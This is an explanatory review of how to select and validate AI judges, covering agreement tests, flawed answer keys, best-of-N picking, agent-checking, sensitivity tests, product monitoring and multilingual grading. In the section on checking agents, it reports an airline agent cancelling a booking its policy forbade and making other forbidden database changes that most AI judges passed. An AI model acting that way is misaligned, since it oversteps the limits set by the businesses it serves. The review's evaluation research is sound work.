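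The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. For labels that already existed, the researchers asked raters about 100 of the items in both formats and used the answers to estimate the response sets for the rest. The judge they then selected was almost as good as one selected with complete data. Marking every reasonable answer takes raters more thought, so each label may cost more.

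### The alternative annotator test

If raters disagree, no match rate can show by itself whether a judge is good enough, because a person would not reach 100% either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore ask whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of its own members does. The test works like this:

1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
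2. Leave one person out. For each item, calculate how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the person left out does.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the judge has beaten that person.
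5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance is made because a judge costs much less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

For example, suppose three experts label 100 items, and the judge and one of the experts are each compared with the other two. The judge matches those two better on 15 items, the expert does on 20, and the remaining 65 are ties. The judge therefore does at least as well on 80% of items and the expert on 85%, which puts the judge 5 points behind, with a standard error of about 6. If the researcher allows a gap of 20 points, the judge's gap is 2.5 standard errors below the limit, and the test counts the judge as beating the expert. If the allowance is 10 points, the gap is only 0.8 standard errors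 below the limit, which is not enough to pass. Passing therefore means that the judge is not worse than the raters by more than the researcher's allowance, which is largest when the raters are experts, and not that the judge is better than the raters or even equal to them.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten collections with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the collections, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied a lot within a task. For photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features such as the number of colours, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge should therefore be tested separately on each feature it will rate.

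Ties weaken the test when one label dominates. In SummEval, the majority score for summary consistency was 5 on 89% of items, so a program that always output 5 would tie with or beat most raters and pass. This helps explain why Mistral 7B ranked first of the six models on SummEval by the test's measure for comparing judges, although its correlation with the experts was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives more weight to items with rare labels.

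They compare judges by the share from step 3, averaged over the people left out. They prove that a judge gets a perfect score by copying the majority vote, or the mean for numerical ratings. Such a judge ties with the person left out when that person agrees with the majority, and wins when that person disagrees, because the majority answer has more support among the people who remain. Choosing a judge by this measure therefore favours judges that reproduce the majority's answer on every item, including the items that the majority got wrong.

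A newer version drops the requirement that the same people label every item, a requirement that rules out most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human labels for each item at random and calculates alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and recalculates alpha. By default, the judge passes if the increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is reliably less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

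The researchers tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, sound and video. Of the 201 combinations of model and collection, 71 passed with one standard prompt, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 collections. The collection mattered more than the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on ratings of persuasiveness or loneliness.

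Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. Replacing one of three labels with random guesses leaves only one of the three pairs of labels unaffected, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. If people's alpha is 0.60, it drops to 0.20 and the guesser fails by a wide margin. If people's alpha is 0.09, it drops by only 0.06, which is less than the allowed 0.091, so the guesser passes. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a random judge never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but began to pass below that, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or higher. Five of the 19 collections in their main results, mostly preferences between generated images, videos or voices, have human agreement below 0.2.

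The researchers could check the test's results against the truth on one dataset, a set of small photographs whose contents are known. People had labelled these photographs with an average accuracy of 94%. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is the best evidence that the test selects accurate judges, although several people are rarely wrong about the same photograph when naming the object in it.

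### The human-likeness test in Judge's Verdict

Nvidia's researchers took a different approach, asking whether a judge would stand out in a group of people. Each of their 54 judges scored the same 1,994 answers as three human experts, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The 36 judges whose correlation with the experts' average was at least 0.80 went on to a second step, which compares kappas:

z = (judge's average kappa with the people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

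The researchers called a judge human-like if z was between −1 and 1, and 23 judges qualified. Another four had a z above 1, meaning they agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers called these "super-consistent" and counted them as passing too.

The second step is much less exact than it looks. Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers and measures how much the pairs differ, not how uncertain the judge's kappa is. The human baseline also changes from judge to judge, which is why Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 while Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753. Differences this small don't justify preferring one judge to another.

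The alternative annotator test counts a judge that agrees unusually well with people as a good representative of the group. Nvidia's researchers say that such a judge may be more reliable than any one person, or may be ignoring subtleties over which people reasonably differ, and that their benchmark can't distinguish between the two. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it doesn't by itself show whether the judge or the people were wrong, as with Claude Opus 5.5 and the Arena voters. GPT-5 Chat failed with a kappa of 0.72, while the older and much less capable Llama 3 70B was among the four super-consistent judges.

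Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the raters. Suppose three people check ten answers that are fluent but wrong. Ann and Ben accept all ten, and Carla rejects them. If the judge also accepts all ten, then when the alternative annotator test leaves Carla out, the judge matches Ann and Ben perfectly and scores higher than Carla, the only rater who was right. In Nvidia's test, accepting the answers raises the judge's average kappa. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their version as well.

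Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the problem when correct answers are available. It compares the judge and each person with those answers instead of with other people, and sets the allowance to zero. The result is the share of people that the judge significantly outperforms, which can be more informative than an average. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but outscores only one of the three people.

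### Errors in human answer keys

Even an answer treated as known is a human label if a person worked it out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with a numerical answer too complicated to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and code execution, solved 49.

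Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra was solving problems here, not grading them, but a judge able to do the physics would also have disagreed with the original key on these problems. Selecting a judge by agreement would have counted that against it.

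The mistakes came from specialists working in their own fields, so carelessness and lack of expertise in the ordinary sense don't explain them well. Anyone makes mistakes on hard problems. An analysis after the final runs also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions. Even a physics calculation can have more than one defensible result in such cases, and the answer key now accepts the answers that follow from the different conventions.

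Errors are far more common in some older benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade answers to the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists. Of 202 questions that need no image, 98 had answers that the benchmark's grading rejected. The experts traced these rejections as follows:

| Source of the error | Questions |
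|---|---|
| The benchmark's question or answer | 86 |
| The automated grader | 4 |
| The model that answered | 8 |

The same review found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a benchmark on condensed matter physics. In a test of graders on the 202 questions, errors in the answer key would have caused about twenty times as many wrong rejections as errors by the grader.

Leaving out the 86 faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. The higher figure is closer to the model's real ability, but it is probably somewhat too high. The model had about 95 correct answers out of 202 before the change and 91 out of 116 after it, so almost all of the increase comes from removing questions it had been marked wrong on. Re-checking only rejected answers also misses questions where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. A fairer audit would also re-examine a random sample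 of the accepted answers.

These cases suggest a way to find out whether a judge has outperformed its raters. The physics case was settled when the experts went through the calculation again and found their own mistake. A team could likewise recheck a sample of the items on which a judge contradicts the human label, preferably with an expert who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge. The recheck is needed because a bad judge also disagrees with people, and it works only for questions whose answer doesn't depend on who is asked.

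### When the human response is the thing measured

For many evaluators, there is no correct answer independent of human judgement. Loudness, for instance, is a sensation, so no calculation can prove listeners wrong about which of two sounds is louder. Omar and colleagues say that human judgement also defines the correct label for response quality. On this view, a loudness meter or an automated judge of preferences cannot outperform people as a whole, and any lasting difference from them is the evaluator's error.

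That is a good reply to the physics examples, but it applies to the response of a population, not to each rating. A listener can still press the wrong button or tire after an hour. An evaluator can therefore be closer to what listeners in general hear than any one listener is.

The answer also depends on whose judgements count. Omar and colleagues examined 350 conversations that people from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, had rated for safety. Four models passed their test when the human labels came from all raters. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. With 13 separate tests, some failures could be due to chance, but three models failing in the same group looks more like a real difference in what people consider unsafe. For uses like this, Omar and colleagues recommend testing each group separately.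 They also offer a stricter version of their test, which fails a judge that makes the panel more uniform than people are.

Many ratings of AI answers mix the rater's perception with questions of fact. When someone votes for the better of two explanations of a physics problem, the vote accurately records their preference, even if the explanation they chose is wrong. An automated judge that predicts such votes well is therefore a good judge of preference, but the votes are evidence of correctness only to the extent that the voters could tell which explanation was right. It is better to ask about preference and correctness separately, and to use experts or worked solutions to assess correctness.

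## Tests of the chosen judge in use

Teams use their chosen judges to pick the best of several answers, check an agent's work or monitor a product for failures. Higher agreement with people doesn't help all of these uses equally. For example, simulations by Guerdan and colleagues suggested that the judge with the highest agreement can be a poor filter when raters are often undecided. A judge's rank can also change from one benchmark to another. Studies of particular uses suggest a different selection target for most of them.

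| Use | Does overall agreement suit it? | What to select for |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking whole systems | Usually | Agreement, plus a check for bias towards any system |
| Picking the best answer to one prompt | Only partly | Quality of the answers picked |
| Checking what agents did | Poorly | Each type of error, weighted by its cost |
| Monitoring a product | Poorly | Share of flags that are real, and share of severe failures caught |
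| Grading in several languages | Only with labels in each language | Agreement within each language |

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers often have a model write several answers to a prompt and use a judge to pick one. The judge then only has to compare answers to the same prompt, but its overall correlation with human scores also depends on how well it recognises which prompts tend to get good answers. In this invented example, each of three prompts has two answers, A and B, scored out of ten.

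| Prompt | Reference scores (A, B) | Judge's scores (A, B) | Better answer | Judge's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8 | 8, 9 | A | B |
| Medium | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | A | B |
| Hard | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | A | B |

Over all six answers the correlation is 0.92, yet the judge picks the worse answer every time.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder form of this problem. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from fairly similar Llama systems. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest score won. Landesberg then calculated how much of the possible improvement over a random pick the judge had captured:

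share of gain = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

The judge's overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but the judge captured only 21.0% of the possible gain in average reference score. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking.

The overall correlation combines agreement about prompts with agreement about answers to the same prompt:

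r = r_b · √(B_J · B_R) + r_w · √(W_J · W_R)

B_J and B_R are the shares of the judge's and the reference's variance that lie between prompts, and W_J and W_R are the shares within prompts. r_b is the correlation between the judge's and the reference's average scores for each prompt, and r_w is the correlation after subtracting those averages. In the table, r_b and the contributions follow from the figures Landesberg reports.

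| Source of variation | Share of judge's variance | Share of reference variance | Correlation | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | 74% | 81% | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Between answers to one prompt | 26% | 19% | 0.27 | 0.06 |

Only 0.06 of the 0.47 came from telling answers to the same prompt apart, which is the only part that helps to pick one.

The data appear to be those described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 supplied the reference scores in place of people. This does not affect the algebra, but it makes the 21% weak evidence about how well the judge would pick the answers that people prefer.

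Tied scores made the picks worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. If all scores followed a normal distribution and never tied, the share of gain would equal r_w, or 27%. The actual share was 21%, and ties probably explain much of the difference.

An adjustment can also raise agreement without improving any decision. Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges to fit the reference more closely, using a curve that never reversed the order of two scores. Overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but the share of gain hardly changed, because the top-scoring answer still had the highest score after rescaling.

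Overall agreement was still a good guide to which judge to choose. These are the results for the five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

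Overall correlation, the usual measure, ranks the five judges in the same order as the share of gain, while correlation within prompts swaps two of them. Overall correlation therefore worked for choosing among these judges, but it made the weaker ones look more useful than they were. Five judges is a small sample, though, and GPT-5.2's large lead may partly reflect its being related to the model that probably supplied the reference scores.

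A judge's measured agreement also depends on the answers in the test set. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the main judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of gain from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at separating similar answers. A team that will use a judge on several drafts from one model should therefore test it on such drafts.

Output format is another setting to test on the exact task. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking the judge to compare the two directly instead of scoring each alone cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of gain from 21% to 61%. Results with four answers were mixed. Direct comparisons did much better than separate scores in one test that covered only some of the possible pairs. In two small tests that covered every pair, they did worse, at 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% against 80% for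 GPT-5, and used about twice as much text. Landesberg also names GPT-5 as the judge for the main result of 21%, which is hard to reconcile with the 80%, so the 21% is not a reliable measure of that model.

### Ranking whole systems

Landesberg accepts that overall measures can be right for ranking whole models over many prompts, provided the judge's mistakes don't favour one system.

Landesberg and Narayan's work supports this and adds a way to check the condition. They tested five systems, one of them instructed to be unhelpful, on 4,961 Arena prompts. They obtained reference scores for a small share of the answers, fitted a curve that predicts the reference score from the judge's score, and applied the curve to all the other answers. The resulting averages put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order when 5% of the answers had reference scores, and 94% across all the sample sizes they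 tried. Five systems make only ten pairs, some of them easy to order, so the method might do less well on systems that are closer in quality.

The check uses a few reference scores from each system. If Y is the reference score and f(S) is the score the curve predicts from the judge's score S, the average of Y − f(S) should be close to zero for every system. For the unhelpful system it was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the predicted scores were much too high. Landesberg and Narayan recommend refitting the curve in such cases or declining to report a score. The same check could reveal a judge that favours one developer's systems, as GPT-6 Luna did in Han and Kim's comparison.

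A judge's errors can make its scores inaccurate and still leave the ranking of systems correct. When Landesberg and Narayan used the judge's raw scores, the usual 95% confidence intervals for a system's average score contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

### Checking what agents did

An AI agent can take actions as well as write text, and a polite transcript may hide a harmful action. Im (2026) studied this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. The agent can look up and alter records in a database, subject to a written policy. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. A company running a real service has no correct database to compare against, so it may ask an AI judge to read the transcript instead.

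Im ran 90 tasks three times with each combination of two agent models and four sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, mostly because it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. It failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

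To find out which was right, two people judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the episodes, without seeing any automated verdict. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. The judge agreed with the human verdict in 58.4% of episodes, and the benchmark's scoring agreed in 81.8%. The judge was only slightly better than a program that passed every episode, which would have agreed in 56.8%.

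In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed all 11 when Im shortened long transcripts and 10 when Im gave it the full transcripts. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended pleasantly, and the judge passed the episode.

Im then gave stronger judges the full transcripts, with and without the policy document. The last two columns count the forbidden changes each evaluator passed and the fully correct episodes it failed.

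| Evaluator | Match with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

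Choosing the judge by agreement would select GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, but that judge passed more than half of the forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught them all but also failed 40 of 55 correct episodes. A match rate counts both mistakes equally, but which prompt is better depends on how harmful each mistake is. Counting only these two kinds of error in this sample, the prompt with the policy is better if passing a forbidden change is more than about five times as bad as failing a correct episode. At five times, the 6 missed changes and 11 false alarms without the policy are equivalent to 6 × 5 + 11 = 41 false alarms, compared with 40 with the policy. A bank might accept the extra false alarms, but a shop that can easily reverse an order probably wouldn't.

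The simple rule uses no language model. It checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it alone otherwise. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it was bound to, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. It cannot detect a permitted change with the wrong details. People found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about changing data was wrong. The rule caught 24 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. Running both might work better than either alone, but Im did not test this.

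The human labels have limits too. Im and a colleague were the two annotators. They agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but their kappa on whether it had followed the policy was only 0.31, even after they had discussed the criteria. All the evaluators agreed with the human labels on policy less often than a program that always answered "compliant" would have. A team would need to define compliance more precisely before it could choose a judge for that question by any measure.

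### Whether verdicts change when they should

The judge in Im's study was consistent but missed important events. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of a judge's construct validity, which changes a text in a known way and checks whether the verdict changes. A good judge's verdict should change when the edit alters the quality being graded and stay the same otherwise.

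They applied the test to judges of whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports "the drug may reduce pain in adults". Changing "adults" to "all patients" widens the scope of the claim, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes it stronger. Both edits should count against the sentence. Reordering its clauses or using more formal wording should not affect the judgement.

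The test has four steps:

1. One language model makes a single small edit to each sentence, and another checks that nothing else has changed.
2. Three people read both versions, without knowing which is the original, and say whether either claims more than the evidence supports. The researchers keep an edit only if most of the readers see the intended effect, or the intended lack of one.
3. Judges from other model families grade every version. The researchers turn the grades into verdicts with a cut-off, chosen for each judge so that at least 90% of its verdicts survive the harmless edits.
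4. They calculate two rates for each judge:

invariance = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

Both rates are necessary because a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity but no invariance.

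The researchers had meant two types of edit, padding a sentence and restating something it already named, to be harmless. The human readers disagreed too often about whether these edits changed the claim, so the researchers dropped both types. That left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity to wider scope | Sensitivity to stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|
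| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 63% | 50% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 91% | 47% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 47% | 35% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% | 36% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 98% | 24% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98% | 10% | 9% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits and changed it after 31.9% of meaningful ones. The two judges least affected by harmless edits were also the least sensitive to meaningful ones, so choosing by steadiness would have selected the worst judges. Every judge responded more to edits that widened a claim's scope than to edits that made the claim stronger. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time.

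The low sensitivity partly results from the test's design. Requiring high invariance forces a strict cut-off, and a judge may lower its grade without crossing that cut-off. All seven judges are also small or low-cost models, and the test covers only one quality of scientific sentences. The differences between judges are more informative than the average because all of them met the same requirement under nearly the same conditions.

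Chen and colleagues also explain why ordinary validation might miss this weakness. They trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer in four public collections of paired answers, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short runs of letters. The programs were right on 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and did best on the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore increase its agreement with such collections by following length or style. Adding edited pairs to the human-labelled sample would reveal this, and a team could then choose the most sensitive configuration among those that ignore harmless edits.

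### Monitoring a deployed product

Failures are rare in a mature product, and this makes false alarms the main problem for a monitor. If a share π of responses are failures, and a judge flags a share t of the failures and a share f of the acceptable responses, then

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where precision is the share of flags that are real failures. Suppose one response in a thousand is a failure and the judge catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, only 8% of its flags are real. Cutting the false alarms to 0.1% raises the precision to 47%.

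*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 AI judges used by MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or cutting off an answer. The judges don't block anything, but analysts review what they flag and decide whether the product needs changing. Over six months the judges flagged about 140,000 failures, and a second judge failed to confirm 94% of them. An upgrade to the grading model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, though the product had not become less accurate.

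For each judge, the team adjusted the grading model, the wording of the criteria, and the number of runs, from one to five. A response now reaches the main queue only if every run fails it. The new wording mostly limited failures to clear cases or problems that dominate the response.

The team did not choose these settings by agreement with human labels. It used two sets of invented cases:

- 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases, to measure how often each judge raised a flag
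- 570 severe failures, each of which a person had reviewed, to check that the judge still caught them

The judges for the most serious problems, such as student safety, had to catch every severe case. The others had to catch enough cases for their purpose. Among the configurations that met these conditions and had consistent instructions, the team preferred the one that raised the fewest flags, then the cheapest.

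| On the 2,482 cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

All 21 judges caught every severe case after the change. The judge for shallow answers, which had flagged 55% of the 2,482 cases, now flagged 0.1%.

The fall in the number of flags is too large to doubt, but the other figures are less certain. The team chose the settings and reported the results on the same cases. It also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, which may help explain why the smaller set of flags contained more real failures. The severe cases were synthetic and deliberately obvious, so catching them all is little evidence that the judges would catch subtler failures in real conversations. Some judges had only 12 such cases, and a judge could catch all 12 and still miss a quarter of similar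 ones. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also report that five further judges, meant to check whether responses followed instructions, still raised too many flags to use.

Requiring several runs to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. If a judge catches a real failure 90% of the time, three independent runs would all catch it only 73% of the time. Runs of the same model usually give the same verdict, so both effects are probably smaller in practice. MagicSchool keeps the cases on which the runs disagree in a separate, lower-priority record. That is reasonable when analysts are looking for patterns to fix later, but Rohlfs and colleagues say it would be wrong for a system that has to stop harm as it happens.

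*MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems, also separates the choice of a working configuration from the benchmark ranking. Its developers chose a prompt for OpenAI's o3 because it improved precision on the largest stream of cases, gave replies that software could read reliably, and kept alerts to a number the reviewers could handle. The prompt did not transfer to other judges, which used the same ten-point scale differently. Anyone who replaces the judge in such a monitor would need to tune the prompt again.

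### Grading in languages without human labels

Even with the right measure of agreement, labels in one language don't show how well a judge works in another. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual work or on low-resource languages (those with little text or labelled data for training models). Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did not check it at all.

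The figure of 23 overstates how much validation took place. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Human ratings are easiest to find in English, where a judge is also least likely to need checking. Three of the eight papers without any check graded text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, citing earlier work on the model's range of languages to justify the choice. Another scored answers in Yorùbá with three commercial models, and a third treated a judge's preferences as correct in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili.

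The review cites evidence that a judge's agreement with people in one language does not carry over to another. In one study, people and judges agreed less when scoring answers in Bengali and Odia. In another, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when people's opinions differed, especially in lower-resource languages and those written in non-Latin scripts. A developer relying on such a judge could wrongly conclude that a model works well in those languages. Newer judges may do better than the older models used in these studies, but only human labels in the language concerned can establish that.

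The review searched only the titles and abstracts of papers in one archive of language research, so its counts are a rough guide to wider practice. It recommends having people label at least a small sample in each language and recording which languages and subjects they know well. Even 50 labels would be enough to detect a judge that is close to guessing between two verdicts, since a match rate of 70% would have a standard error of 6.5 points.
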